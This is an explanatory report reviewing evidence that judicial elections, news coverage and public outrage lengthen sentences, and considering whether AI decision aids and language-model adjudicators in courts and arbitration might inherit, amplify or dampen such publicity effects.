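# Media coverage, elections and public outrage in human judging, and what they imply for AI adjudicators

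## Legal discretion, public pressure and the kinds of AI used in deciding cases

Public pressure on courts can come from news coverage of a crime or trial, an election that a judge must win to stay in office, or anger at a defendant. Economists, political scientists and psychologists have measured its effect on legal decisions, mostly in the United States, and have found that elections and news coverage can change sentences. A publicity effect is the change such pressure causes in a legal outcome when the facts of the case stay the same.

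Courts and arbitration bodies now give part of their work to AI systems. Some estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court, while others read a case file and draft a ruling. These systems may pass on, increase or reduce the effects of publicity, depending on what they do and who makes the final decision. In this report, "adjudicator" means whoever or whatever makes that decision, whether a judge, a jury, an arbitrator or an AI system.

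### Where the law leaves a choice

Public pressure can change a judge's decision only where the law leaves room for choice, and it leaves judges a lot of room on bail. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until trial or must first post money. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) explains that the legal purpose of bail is to protect the community and give the defendant a reason to return to court, so the judge is essentially predicting what one person will do. In August 2018, police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested Keith White on drug, gun and traffic charges, and a judge set bail at $7,500. White could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial, though a different judge might have let him go home without posting money.

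Legislatures usually set a maximum sentence for each offense and sometimes a minimum, and the judge chooses within those limits. The federal courts and a number of states also have sentencing guidelines, typically a grid that combines the seriousness of the offense with the defendant's criminal record to give a range in months. Federal judges must calculate that range, but it has been only advisory since the Supreme Court's 2005 decision in *United States v. Booker*. They can choose any sentence within the range, or go outside it and give reasons. A sentence above the range is called an upward departure.

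In civil cases, juries often have discretion over how much money to award. Compensatory damages repay a loss, and the evidence nearly fixes the sum for hospital bills and missed wages, but not for pain or humiliation. Punitive damages are added to punish the wrongdoer and deter others, and the juries that set them usually get little guidance on the amount. Judges can cut an award afterwards, some states cap awards by statute, and the Supreme Court indicated in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. Even with these limits, a jury can choose between, for example, $50,000 and $500,000 for the same conduct.

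### How American judges get and keep their seats

Federal trial and appeals judges have little to fear from voters, because the president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and they serve for life. But state courts produce 94 percent of felony convictions, and 87 percent of state judges, spread across 39 states, face elections of some kind. Both numbers come from *How Judicial Elections Impact Criminal Cases* (Berry, 2015), a review for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute. The figures are more than ten years old, but the basic picture is familiar to American lawyers.

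Judicial elections take several forms. In a partisan election, candidates appear on the ballot with a party label, and in a nonpartisan election they run against each other without one. In a retention election, the sitting judge has no opponent, and voters decide yes or no on whether the judge should stay. Retention elections usually follow appointment by a governor, who often chooses from a commission's list. In some states the governor or the legislature also decides on reappointment, so the judge has to worry more about officials than about voters.

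Alabama's judges, from the trial courts to the supreme court, run in contested partisan elections every six years, while Pennsylvania's trial judges face a retention vote every ten. A long term lets researchers compare the same judge far from an election and close to one.

### Four routes from the public to the decision

Publicity can change a decision by giving the adjudicator information. Coverage may reveal that a type of fraud has spread through a county, or that a neighborhood is frightened. A judge who lawfully weighs deterrence or harm to the community could reasonably take that into account. If publicity affects the sentence only by supplying such information, the change may not be an error, and it should disappear when the same information is already in the case file.

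Elections add a threat to the judge's career, and much of that threat has come through television advertising. Berry reports that in the 2013–14 cycle, 56 percent of the advertisements in state supreme court races discussed candidates' records in criminal cases, up from a previous high of 33 percent. One advertisement in 2014 attacked Justice Lloyd Karmeier of Illinois for giving "easy bail" to a woman later convicted of murdering her four-year-old stepson. Karmeier kept his seat with 60.8 percent of the vote, just above the 60 percent that Illinois requires.

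The threat pushes judges mainly towards severity. As McKay describes, everybody can see the mistake when a judge releases a defendant who then commits a crime, but nobody can see it when a judge jails one who would have behaved well, since the good behavior never happens. An adjudicator who wants to avoid visible mistakes will therefore detain too many people. This pressure probably matters most just before an election and in cases involving crimes that make good campaign advertisements, and hardly at all for a judge with life tenure.

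Judges with life tenure are still exposed to news coverage. Heavy coverage of one carjacking may bring carjacking readily to mind, and crimes that come readily to mind tend to seem more common and more dangerous than they are. This could affect a defendant who has no connection with the reported crime. The effect should also appear among appointed judges and jurors, and it should fade as the story does.

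Anger works differently again, because it is usually about the person on trial. Jurors may agree closely on how outrageous a company's behavior was but have no idea how to convert that outrage into dollars, which the law still requires them to do. Anger can have more influence when jurors have a wider range of amounts to choose from, so punitive damages are the natural place to look for its effects.

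These routes can operate together in a single case, but distinguishing them matters for AI because not all of them apply to it. A computer program does not stand for re-election, but it can take in information, including angry text if it is built to process text.

### From no algorithm to automatic decision

The economist Alex Albright, whose work McKay presents, arranges decisions along a spectrum with four steps. In the first, people decide without any algorithm. In the second, an algorithm gives them a prediction. In the third, it also recommends what to do. In the fourth, a rule that relies on the algorithm determines the outcome, and nobody exercises discretion. Systems in the second and third steps are decision aids, because a human still makes the choice.

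Kentucky shows how a prediction differs from a recommendation. The state has used a formal assessment of defendants before trial since 1976. The version that took effect in March 2011 had twelve yes-or-no questions worth up to 24 points in total, including 7 for a new charge while another case was pending, 2 for prior misdemeanor convictions, 2 for a history of drug or alcohol abuse, and 2 for lacking a verified local address held for at least a year. The total is a risk score, a statistical estimate of how likely the defendant is to miss court or be rearrested. A defendant with all four of these features scored 13, which counted as moderate risk. One more point, for having no verified means of support, made the same person high risk. Judges saw the category but not the score.

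In June 2011 the legislature passed a law recommending that judges set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for those at high risk. The risk assessment's questions and points stayed the same, so judges learned nothing new about any defendant. The law added a policy threshold between 13 and 14 points and an official recommendation for defendants below it. A judge who still required money bail from a moderate-risk defendant was now departing from that recommendation, which is called an override.

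Language models' place on this spectrum depends on how courts use them. These AI systems learn from large amounts of text and can read a case file and write a decision. Using one to find precedents is close to deciding a case without algorithms. A draft ruling from one is something like a recommendation that gives reasons but has no published threshold for anyone to inspect. If the court issued that draft unread, the decision would effectively be automatic.

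Language models also differ from point scores in the information they can take in. None of Kentucky's twelve questions is about news coverage, so today's news cannot change the score, though it can change what the judge does with it. A language model works from whatever text it receives, and a case file may contain a furious victim statement or a newspaper clipping.

### How far courts and arbitrators have gone by 2026

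AI use is common among American federal judges, but most do not use it often. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) wrote to a random sample of 502 judges in December 2025 and got 112 replies. More than 60 percent of respondents had used an AI tool in their judicial work, 22.4 percent did so weekly or daily, and 38.4 percent never had. Legal research was by far the most common purpose. These numbers are rough, because fewer than a quarter of the judges responded and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

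Some state courts are going further and using AI to help draft rulings. Los Angeles County's superior court began testing a tool from the company Learned Hand in February 2026, under a contract worth roughly $314,000. CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026) reports that the tool combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Six judges and their research attorneys were using it, mainly in civil cases, to do research, summarize motions and help draft tentative rulings. The contract also allows its use on criminal motions to suppress evidence and for relief after conviction. The court told CalMatters that it was testing the tool only on motions that judges had already decided, although the contract permits its use in live cases. One Los Angeles judge feared that courts would take the tool's first analysis as a reference point and "get stuck" to it. According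 to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026), Learned Hand's founder says that courts in ten states use the software, including the Michigan Supreme Court.

The best evidence on how such a tool affects a court system comes from Pakistan. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built JudgeGPT, an assistant that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models and a library of about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes. For each question, the system retrieves the ten most relevant passages and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. They then randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. Of these judges, 1,197 got the tool and training in how to use it, 180 got the tool and a general course on technology and law, and 182 got only the general course.

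Use depended mostly on training. Judges who took the tailored course submitted about 212 more prompts than the control group, while those who took the general course submitted only about 25 more. Districts with more of the early-trained judges also resolved more cases. At the median district's level of exposure, the gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3 percent, with no rise in appeals. Although the trial was randomized, this estimate is less secure than that implies, because Pakistan's court statistics do not identify individual judges. Mehmood and colleagues therefore had to compare whole districts over time, with only one year of data after the rollout.

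The chat logs may matter more for public pressure. In nearly 60 percent of prompts, judges asked for explanations of law or procedure. In about a fifth, they had already settled the conclusion and wanted help with the text. In the remaining fifth, they asked the model to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning or write an order without much input of their own. So judges were using a tool that its makers introduced as an assistant to make some of their decisions, at least in draft. The trial found no decline in the quality of the opinions and no increase in gender or religious bias, but it did not measure whether judges with the tool respond more or less to publicity.

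Private arbitration, in which the parties agree to let someone other than a court decide, has come closest to using an AI adjudicator. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association opened its AI Arbitrator for two-party construction disputes without live hearings. The association trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The system summarizes the claims, the parties correct the summaries, and the system then analyzes the issues and drafts an award for a human arbitrator to revise and issue. According to the association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the parties never see that draft, and "early results" show 20 to 25 percent faster resolution. But Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had produced no awards as of March 2026, partly because both sides must consent to its use, so it is unclear what finished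 cases those results could be based on.

Some authorities want to keep generative AI from deciding cases. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026) describes guidelines adopted by Quebec's courts that let judges use generative AI to polish or translate their own text, but not to weigh evidence, reason about the law or determine an outcome. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that California's state senate approved a bill in January 2026 that would bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. The American Arbitration Association opposed the bill. Researchers have already tested language models as judges in experiments, without a human approving the decisions.

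### Inherit, amplify, dampen

Sensitivity is how much an adjudicator's decisions move when public pressure changes. Level is how severe or generous the decisions are on average, whatever the pressure happens to be at the moment. For one fixed set of facts, the simplest way to write this is

sentence = level + sensitivity × pressure

with pressure at 0 in a quiet week and at 1 in a week of headlines. Suppose a judge would give a certain burglar 24 months in a quiet week and 27 while burglaries fill the front page. The level is 24, the sensitivity is 3, and those three months are the publicity effect.

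An AI system amplifies the effect of public pressure if decisions are more sensitive to it with the system than without, and dampens the effect if they are less sensitive. If the system only advises, the right comparison is between judges' decisions with and without the advice, because a steady score does not help much if judges override it whenever a case is in the news.

Inheriting is about the past. A system inherits a publicity effect if past public pressure has shaped its outputs, that is, if those outputs would be different had the decisions and texts it learned from arisen without the pressure. Some invented numbers for the same burglar show how the terms can combine:

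| Who decides | Quiet week | Week of headlines | Sensitivity | Compared with the judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 24 months | 27 months | 3 | – |
| Judge with a decision aid | 24 | 25 | 1 | Dampens |
| Language model that reads the coverage | 24 | 30 | 6 | Amplifies |
| Fixed formula that learned from sentences in a year of headlines | 27 | 27 | 0 | Dampens completely, and inherits |

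The fixed formula does not respond to current coverage, but even in quiet weeks it adds three months to the burglar's sentence because of past headlines that everyone may have forgotten. A researcher who tested only for a response to current coverage would miss this problem.

A system can also inherit sensitivity to outrage from its training data. A language model trained on text in which outrage and long prison sentences go together may respond to outrage in a new case file. If a system is severe overall, that doesn't by itself prove it inherited the severity, since the officials who chose its threshold may have wanted more severe outcomes. Distinguishing the two requires knowing which decisions the system learned from and what was in the news when they were made.

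## Sentences as a judge's election approaches

Elections are the form of public pressure whose timing is easiest to identify, because a judge knows years ahead when voters will decide. An electoral cycle in sentencing is a regular rise in severity as a judge's next election approaches. If pressure is scaled from 0 just after one election to 1 on the day of the next, sensitivity is the number of months that the approaching vote adds to a sentence.

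### Why judges might fear voters who know nothing about them

Few voters know anything about trial judges, and most sitting judges win their elections. But the political scientists Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon argued in *Accountability and Coercion* (2004) that the voters' ignorance is itself a reason for judges to worry about elections.

They argue that hardly anyone outside the courthouse can follow hundreds of sentences, and that a single sentence means little without the details of the case. Voters instead rely on "fire alarms", Huber and Gordon's term for when a police union, a victims' group, a legislator or a reporter publicizes one decision that looks wrong. That one case can decide the vote of someone who knows nothing else about the judge. In 1986 a Chicago judge lost an election after acquitting a man accused of attacking a police officer.

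Public outcry over sentences is nearly always about leniency. Almost every convict complains that the sentence is too long, so voters learn nothing from the complaint, and wrongful punishment tends to come to light years later. But a released prisoner who commits another crime makes the news at once, much as with the bail decisions McKay describes. Even liberal voters, who might object to excessive sentences if they knew of them, mostly hear about sentences that look too short.

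Judges want to give the sentences they think are right, but they also want to keep their jobs, and the risk of losing a job in ten years matters less to them than the risk of losing it next month. If a judge discounts the future by 10 percent a year (an illustrative figure), keeping the seat matters about 35 percent as much ten years before the vote as it does on election day. Voters may also have short memories, which makes early leniency even safer. So the judge starts the term sentencing more or less as she thinks right and gets harsher as the vote approaches.

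Huber and Gordon predict that no judge will become more lenient as an election approaches. They expect judges who are already harsh to change little, because those judges have little to fear. In the usual theory of elections, officials on both sides of the typical voter move towards that voter's views, so a harsh judge in a liberal district should become more lenient.

High re-election rates are consistent with this theory. Judges who win easily may be independent of the public, or they may have given it what it wants because they feared losing. Huber and Gordon cite Aspin and Hall's survey of 645 judges in ten states with retention elections, which found that the elections shape judges' behavior even though judges are unlikely to lose.

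### Pennsylvania's ten-year terms

Pennsylvania has a big advantage for research on such an effect, although its ten-year terms and retention votes make it look like a poor place to find one. Judges in the same county come up for election in different years, so a statewide change in crime or sentencing practice reaches some of them early in their terms and others late.

Huber and Gordon collected 22,095 sentences for aggravated assault, rape and robbery from 1990 to 1999 and looked at the minimum time a prisoner must serve before parole. For each sentence, they divided the days the judge had served in the current term by 3,653, the number of days in ten years. They then estimated how sentences changed with that fraction, holding constant the guideline range, the crime, any weapon, the number of counts, the plea, and the defendant's age, sex and race. In the strictest version, they compared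 each of 425 judges only with the same judge at other times.

A judge about to face a vote preferred a sentence 2.9 to 4.3 months longer than a judge who had just won would prefer, with the lowest figure coming from the strictest version of the analysis. These figures estimate what judges would choose without statutory minimums and maximums, which sometimes stop them from going lower or higher. Huber and Gordon calculate that the actual difference in an average case is two or three months, or roughly 8 to 12 percent of the average sentence of almost 25 months. They also give a range of 24 to 37 percent, but it compares the unrestricted change with the median sentence, which is only about 12 months. Over the whole sample, the extra time came to between 1,818 and 2,705 years, or about a month to a month and a half per sentence.

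Huber and Gordon found a large rise in sentences before elections in liberal districts, and none that they could distinguish from zero in moderate and conservative ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if judges everywhere were more lenient than their voters and gave in when they had to, because a lenient judge has furthest to move in a conservative district. Huber and Gordon also checked whether the harshest judges soften before elections, but even the harshest judge in the sample became more severe, by about two and a half months. However, they guessed harshness from a judge's age, sex and experience as a prosecutor, which are weak evidence of anyone's views on punishment.

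The effect could have other explanations. Judges may get harsher with experience, but when Huber and Gordon controlled for years on the bench, the estimate only shrank to between 1.5 and 2.4 months. Prosecutors also face elections, but their four-year terms cannot line up with judges' ten-year terms, which run on several different schedules. The effect was somewhat smaller in judges' later terms, when many are close to retirement and may be reassured by a comfortable first win.

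### Washington's judges and the guideline range

Washington State's trial judges run in nonpartisan elections every four years. Berdejó and Yuchtman (2012), in *Crime, Punishment, and Politics*, studied 276,119 felony sentences that 265 of these judges imposed between July 1995 and December 2006. They focused on 18,447 sentences for assault, murder, rape and robbery, the crimes that dominate newspaper stories about sentencing. The average sentence of about 67 months grew by 6.8 months, or 10 percent, from the beginning to the end of a judge's election cycle.

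Most of the increase came from upward departures, which are sentences above the guideline range. Until 2004, a Washington judge could exceed the range after finding special circumstances, and judges did so in about 6 percent of serious cases. The probability of an upward departure rose by 3 percentage points over the electoral cycle, half the average rate. When Berdejó and Yuchtman recalculated the results as if no judge had left the range, the cycle almost disappeared. Most of the extra prison time therefore seems to have come from much longer sentences for a small number of defendants.

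If that is right, limiting departures should shrink the cycle. In *Blakely v. Washington* (2004), the Supreme Court ruled that a judge cannot go above the range unless a jury finds the special circumstances or the defendant admits them. Berdejó and Yuchtman had too little post-ruling data to know whether the cycle had shrunk or judges had started adding time within the range instead.

Washington's judges all run in presidential election years, so something else that happens in those years could explain why sentences get longer before judges' elections. Berdejó and Yuchtman rule out the elections of mayors, who run in odd-numbered years, and local prosecutors, who run in midterm years. The governor and attorney general run in the same years as judges, but they campaign until November, while a judge without a challenger is safe once the filing deadline passes at the end of July. Unchallenged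 judges gave shorter sentences after July.

Judges in their last term before retirement showed no sentencing cycle, though the same judges had shown one in earlier terms. The cycle was also absent from sentences for less visible crimes and from Oregon, where judges run on a different schedule. The comparison with retiring judges is the most persuasive because they worked in the same court system, with the same guidelines and prosecutors, and differed only in not facing another election.

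Lawyers might also have timed or negotiated cases differently. Defendants pleaded guilty slightly less often just before elections (87.7 percent) than just after (89.2 percent), but guideline ranges were about the same. Cases took five days longer to reach sentencing at the end of the cycle, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Leaving pleas and guideline ranges out of the calculation hardly changed the result.

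Judges in the sample filed for re-election 456 times but faced a primary opponent only 39 times. Most of them were apparently responding to the mere possibility of a challenger.

### Clear cycles in only a few states

The early studies covered only four states, though they made electoral cycles look like a general feature of American courts. *Rules Versus Norms* (Dippel and Poyker, 2021) collected records from ten states and applied the same method in each to assaults, murders, rapes and robberies. In the table, the margin is about two standard errors in either direction, so if an estimate is smaller than its margin, the true effect could easily be zero.

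| State | How sitting judges keep their seats | Races with a challenger | Change over the cycle (months) | Margin (months) | Average sentence (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Nonpartisan election | 32% | +4.3 | ±10.8 | 74 |
| Georgia | Nonpartisan election | 13% | +1.0 | ±7.3 | 69 |
| Kentucky | Nonpartisan election | 33% | +0.3 | ±18.4 | 166 |
| Minnesota | Nonpartisan election | 10% | +2.6 | ±4.8 | 88 |
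| North Carolina | Nonpartisan election | 38% | +3.0 | ±2.4 | 43 |
| Alabama | Partisan election | 31% | +4.4 | ±17.8 | 134 |
| Tennessee | Partisan election | 37% | +3.8 | ±14.7 | 139 |
| Pennsylvania | Retention election | 34% | +15.2 | ±10.1 | 70 |
| Colorado | Retention election | 27% | −0.5 | ±21.7 | 159 |
| Virginia | Reappointment by legislature | 0% | −7.7 | ±14.4 | 70 |

Only North Carolina and Pennsylvania have estimates larger than their margins of error. With another way of calculating the errors, which Dippel and Poyker prefer, Washington's estimate exceeds its margin and Pennsylvania's does not. They count all three states as having cycles, but only North Carolina's is clear under both methods. Pennsylvania's 15 months is also several times what Huber and Gordon found for the 1990s, which is a reason not to treat either number as precise. Washington's estimate comes from 2004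 to 2015, almost entirely after *Blakely*, and is smaller than the earlier 6.8 months, but its margin is far too wide to attribute the difference to the ruling.

The results for the other states are mostly inconclusive. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Common are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing?* (2019, revised 2020), Dippel and Poyker concluded that Georgia, Kentucky and Minnesota have no cycle and that Alabama, Colorado and Tennessee are inconclusive. The 2021 figures suggest this was too confident about Georgia and Kentucky. Of the six states, only Minnesota has data that can exclude a 10 percent rise in sentences, which would be about 7 months in Georgia and 17 months in Kentucky.

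Dippel and Poyker also asked why some states have stronger cycles, and found that the best predictor was how often sitting judges face a challenger. An extra 10 percentage points of challenged races was associated with a cycle about 2.8 months steeper, while term length and the type of election predicted much less. They call this result suggestive, which seems fair for a comparison of ten states. Kentucky and Tennessee show no clear cycle, even though their judges face challengers about as often as judges in Washington and North Carolina. Pennsylvania's challenge rate of 34 percent is partly the share of "no" votes in retention elections.

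Kansas allows a cleaner comparison because some of its districts hold partisan elections and others hold retention elections, all under the same state law. Gordon and Huber found in 2007 that sentences there rose before partisan elections but not before retention elections. Custom may matter as well as law. One sitting judge told Dippel and Poyker that running against a sitting judge is "frowned upon" in their state, while a judge elsewhere described open competition for seats.

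### North Carolina's rotating judges

Sentences could rise before contested elections for reasons other than judges seeking votes. A judge who may soon lose their job is under stress, which can affect decisions. The district may also change at election time, with a sheriff campaigning and the police making different arrests. *Electoral Sentencing Cycles* (Abrams, Galbiati and colleagues, 2019) separated these explanations using North Carolina, where judges are elected in one district but must move to a different court every six months. The state's chief justice sets the schedule, and districts hold their elections in different years.

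A judge facing a contested election is under stress in every courtroom where she sits. If she visits a district with its own contested judicial election, she is also exposed to the campaign atmosphere, but nobody there can vote for her. At home, she experiences the stress and the atmosphere in front of her own voters. The effect of wanting votes is therefore the change in her sentences at home minus the change when she visits a district with an election.

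Abrams and colleagues studied 343,776 felony cases from 1998 to 2010. Of the judges' elections, 54 percent were contested, and sitting judges won only 44 percent of those. In their home districts, judges gave sentences about 30 days longer between 18 and 6 months before a contested election than in periods far from one, and about 19 days longer in the last six months. Abrams and colleagues report a rise of around 10 percent, though 30 days is nearer 8 percent of the average 380-day sentence. When the same judges sat in other districts, their sentences were slightly shorter than usual over the same 18 months, whether or not the district had an election, but those differences could be due to chance.

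Judges without an opponent showed little change even at home. Their sentences rose by 15 days at most, and the evidence for that rise is weak. The comparison between opposed and unopposed judges is less reliable than the one between home and away, because challengers may choose judges who already look vulnerable. But it agrees with the pattern in Kansas, and probably with the one across states.

The increase was concentrated among the longest sentences, as in Washington. At its height, it was 43 to 49 days for white defendants and 15 to 19 days for Black defendants. Women and juveniles saw no increase. Abrams and colleagues suggest that judges get less credit for being tough on people whom voters see as vulnerable. The racial pattern is not consistent across states. Dippel and Poyker found no statistically reliable racial difference in the nine states where they could test for one, and they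 cite earlier work in Kansas that found a larger rise for minority defendants.

### When local voters want something else

In the evidence so far, elections have only made sentences longer, but in North Carolina judges also became more lenient when their voters changed. Trial judges there ran statewide until 1996, and then a law known as Bill 41 gave each district its own judicial elections. Each judge now answered to a single district, which might be much more liberal or more conservative than the state as a whole.

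Boston and Silveira (2023), in *The Electoral Connection in Court*, compared prison sentences before and after the change, using each district's vote in the 2000 presidential election to measure how conservative it was. Judges became more lenient in liberal districts, with larger shifts in more liberal ones, and harsher in moderately conservative districts. Sentences did not change in the most conservative districts, where the theory predicts the biggest increase. Judges there were more likely to leave office by 2002, through defeat or retirement, which Boston and Silveira read as punishment for failing to adapt.

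Judges therefore adapt to voters in both directions, but only for part of the range. The evidence is also lopsided, since only 4,950 of the 135,481 sentences date from before the reform. Because Bill 41 changed who the voters were, the study measures how each judge's overall severity shifted, not how it changed as an election approached. A judge in a liberal district could become more lenient overall and still get harsher in the last year of a term. Huber and Gordon's steepest electoral cycles were in Pennsylvania's liberal districts.

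### The campaign against Judge Persky

In 2016 Judge Aaron Persky of Santa Clara County, California, sentenced the Stanford swimmer Brock Turner to six months in jail. A jury had convicted Turner of three felony counts of sexual assault on an incapacitated woman. CalMatters (2018) wrote that the case came to stand for a justice system that takes crimes against women too lightly. According to The Royal Gazette's *Everyone loses when California recalls an elected judge*, Persky had followed the Probation Department's recommendation, and Turner served three months. The Stanford law professor Michele Dauber started a campaign to recall Persky, and in June 2018 he became the first California judge recalled by voters since 1932.

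A recall lets voters remove an official before the term ends, so the threat to a judge's career can grow within days at any point in the electoral cycle. That makes the Persky campaign a useful test of public anger at a judge. In *Incentive Effects of Recall Elections* (2022), Gordon and Yntiso found a large, abrupt increase in sentence severity associated with the campaign in six California counties. The 2020 version of the study, *A Silent Corrupting Force?*, examined more than 22,000 sentences by other judges, who had no part in Turner's case, and matched over 12,000 of those sentences to arrest records.

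The main weakness of this design is that anything else that changed in California's courts at the same time would look like an effect of the campaign. Arrest records help, because the police write them before a prosecutor or judge has made any decision. Slow changes in crime or opinion are also a less plausible explanation for an abrupt jump than for a gradual rise.

The recall campaign began as a protest against leniency towards Turner, a privileged man, but the harsher sentencing that followed did not fall mainly on privileged defendants, or even on people convicted of sex crimes. A former judge from the same county, who had opposed the recall, wrote in The Emancipator (2023) that it led to centuries of extra prison time. Black and brown defendants bore a disproportionate share of that time.

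### Votes, information and the judge's career

The threat to judges' careers best explains these cycles, because sentences rose where a judge's own seat was at risk and the people affected by the sentence could vote on it. Retiring judges in Washington did not respond to elections, as they should have if elections worked by giving judges information, since they could learn the same things about their communities as their colleagues. Visiting judges in North Carolina did not become harsher in districts where an election was under way, which they should have if campaigns made crime more vivid in judges' minds.

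Judges who show no electoral cycle may still feel the threat of losing an election. A judge who worries about voters constantly will be severe throughout the term, so comparing early and late sentences will show no difference. Kentucky's flat estimate could come from independent judges or from permanently cautious ones. Taylor (2021), in *Judicial Selection and Criminal Punishment*, followed state sentencing and incarceration rates over 38 years and found that states that re-elect their trial judges are generally more punitive than states without judicial elections. States differ in many other ways, so that comparison is much less secure than one within a single judge's term, but it suggests an effect on the overall level of punishment that studies of electoral cycles would miss.

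Replacing elections with appointments would not necessarily remove the problem. Huber and Gordon point out that judges might respond in the same way to any periodic review, including one by a governor or a commission. Virginia's judges, whom the legislature reappoints, show no sign of sentencing more harshly as reappointment approaches, though the estimate is too rough to settle the question. The sentencing data also cannot show whether judges are too harsh before an election or too lenient after one. Either way, two people who commit the same crime and come before the same judge can get different sentences because one is sentenced closer to an election.

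## News coverage of judges, of crime and of the case at hand

Voters deciding whether to keep a trial judge often depend on the local newspaper. News can also affect jurors, who don't face election. A juror who saw a report about a murder the night before may sentence a robber differently, and one who read about the robber himself may have made up her mind before the trial began. The evidence on coverage of judges and of unrelated crimes comes from real sentences, while most of the evidence on coverage of the defendant's own case comes from mock juries.

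### Judges whose names appear in the paper

Newspapers write more about judges who hear shocking cases or pass unusual sentences, so comparing heavily covered judges with rarely covered ones would be misleading. In *The Judge, the Politician, and the Press*, Lim, Snyder and Strömberg (2015) avoided this problem by using data on where newspapers were sold. They combined about 1.5 million criminal sentences from 1986 to 2006 with data on newspaper coverage of 9,828 trial judges.

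A newspaper has more reason to report on a court if its readers live in that court's district. The American Economic Association's *How do politicians respond to media scrutiny?* (2015) gives an example from Florida. The district around Jacksonville contains 76 percent of the readers of the Florida Times-Union, which dominates the local market. The Orlando Sentinel sells most of its copies outside the Orlando court's district, so Orlando judges get less attention, for reasons unrelated to how they sentence.

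Lim and colleagues call this match "congruence", and it runs from 0 to 1. An early draft of the study, Lim, Snyder and Strömberg (2010), in *Measuring Media Influence on U.S. State Courts*, shows how to calculate it. For each newspaper, multiply its share of all newspaper sales in the district by the share of its own readers who live there, then add up the results:

congruence = sum of (market share in the district × share of the paper's readers in the district)

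Suppose one paper has 75 percent of the newspaper sales in a district, and 80 percent of its readers live there. A second paper has the other 25 percent of sales, and 20 percent of its readers live there. Congruence is 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20, or 0.65. The formula leaves out the total number of papers sold, which is useful because newspaper readership is correlated with education and income.

Congruence predicts coverage. In the 2010 data, the average judge appeared in about nine articles per paper per year, and about a third of all the articles mentioned sentencing. A judge in a perfectly matched district could expect about 24 more articles than one in a district with no match. Few people read a newspaper from cover to cover, so Lim and colleagues estimate that the average person read only about four of those 24 extra articles.

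Coverage made sentences for violent crimes significantly longer, but only among judges who run in nonpartisan elections. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez (2016) report in *A careerist judge with two concerns* that eight more articles per judge per year lengthened these sentences by 3.4 percent, or about 5.7 months. Those two figures imply an average sentence of around 14 years, far above the average for serious crimes in most of the states that Dippel and Poyker studied, so the percentage is safer to apply elsewhere. The 3.4 percent increase is about a third of the 10 percent rise that Berdejó and Yuchtman found over an electoral cycle in Washington.

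The lack of a clear effect among partisan and appointed judges makes the result more convincing. If well-matched districts simply had worse crimes or tougher prosecutors, sentences there should be longer no matter how judges were chosen. Newspapers in the 2010 data also wrote about appointed judges roughly as often as about elected ones. Party labels may explain why partisan judges respond less. According to the American Economic Association's account of the argument, voters rely on a party's name when it is on the ballot, but in a nonpartisan race they have little to go on except perhaps a few articles about the sitting judge. Lim and colleagues found no significant effect for partisan and appointed judges, but this does not rule out a small one.

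The 2010 draft's main result was instead that coverage made elected judges follow local opinion more closely, but did not by itself make sentences longer. Lim and colleagues measured local opinion by votes on ballot measures about crime, and severity by where a sentence fell between the shortest and longest sentences for the same offense in the same state and year. Where support for the tougher side was 10 percentage points higher, sentences were about 3 percentage points higher in that range in poorly matched districts and almost 7 points higher in well-matched ones.

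These results may be more similar than they look. The tougher side won more than 65 percent of the vote on average in those ballot measures, so in most places a judge who followed the voters would be harsher. It remains unclear whether heavy coverage would make a judge more lenient in a district whose voters want leniency.

The study also covers a kind of newspaper market that has since shrunk, and local television was never much of a substitute. Lim and colleagues searched more than 10,600 local television stories from 1998 for the word "judge" and found 12, none of them about sentencing.

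### Why publicity can make a careful judge harsher

Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez built a mathematical model to explain why news coverage can make sentencing worse, even though judges have more reason to avoid mistakes that will become public.

The judge in their model wants people to think that she is competent and not soft on crime. The public believes that some judges always give light sentences but can't tell which ones. Coverage of a case makes people more likely to learn what the correct sentence was. If they learn that a harsh sentence was wrong, the judge looks less competent, but she cannot be one of the soft judges. If they learn that a light sentence was wrong, she looks less competent and possibly soft.

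A mistaken light sentence therefore harms the judge more than a mistaken harsh one. When reporters are paying attention, a judge who is sure of the law can still give the correct sentence with some confidence, but one who is unsure has a reason to choose the harsh sentence. In the model, coverage has this effect only if the public thinks a moderate share of judges are soft. If people think hardly any are soft, the judge follows her own reading of the law with or without coverage. If they think very many are, she is always harsh.

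The model can apply to judges who are not elected, because the audience could be a governor, other judges or anyone else whose opinion matters to the judge's career. However, it does not explain why Lim and colleagues found a clear effect only among nonpartisan elected judges. Perhaps other judges care less about what newspaper readers think of them.

### The evening news before a verdict

Television rarely names local judges, but it regularly reports crimes. Philippe and Ouss (2017), in *No Hatred or Malice, Fear or Affection*, asked whether these crime reports change the sentences of defendants in unrelated cases. They matched 16,342 felony convictions in French criminal courts between 2004 and 2010 with the 8 p.m. national news on TF1 and France 2, which averaged about 8 million and 5 million viewers, respectively.

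These courts try the most serious crimes, such as murder, rape and armed robbery. During the study period, nine jurors normally sat with three professional judges. After a conviction, they voted on the sentence immediately, typically in whole years and without strict guidelines. French law has no plea bargaining for these cases, so prosecutors and defendants could not make a deal to avoid a trial when news coverage was unfavorable.

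Courts set trial dates months in advance, and half of the defendants came to trial more than three years after the crime, so what was on television the evening before a verdict was close to random. Philippe and Ouss compared sentences that followed evenings with crime stories to those that followed evenings without any, controlling for the offense, the county, the time of year and the defendant's record. Their main measure left out stories about trials and legislation, so that coverage of the defendant's own trial could not produce the result.

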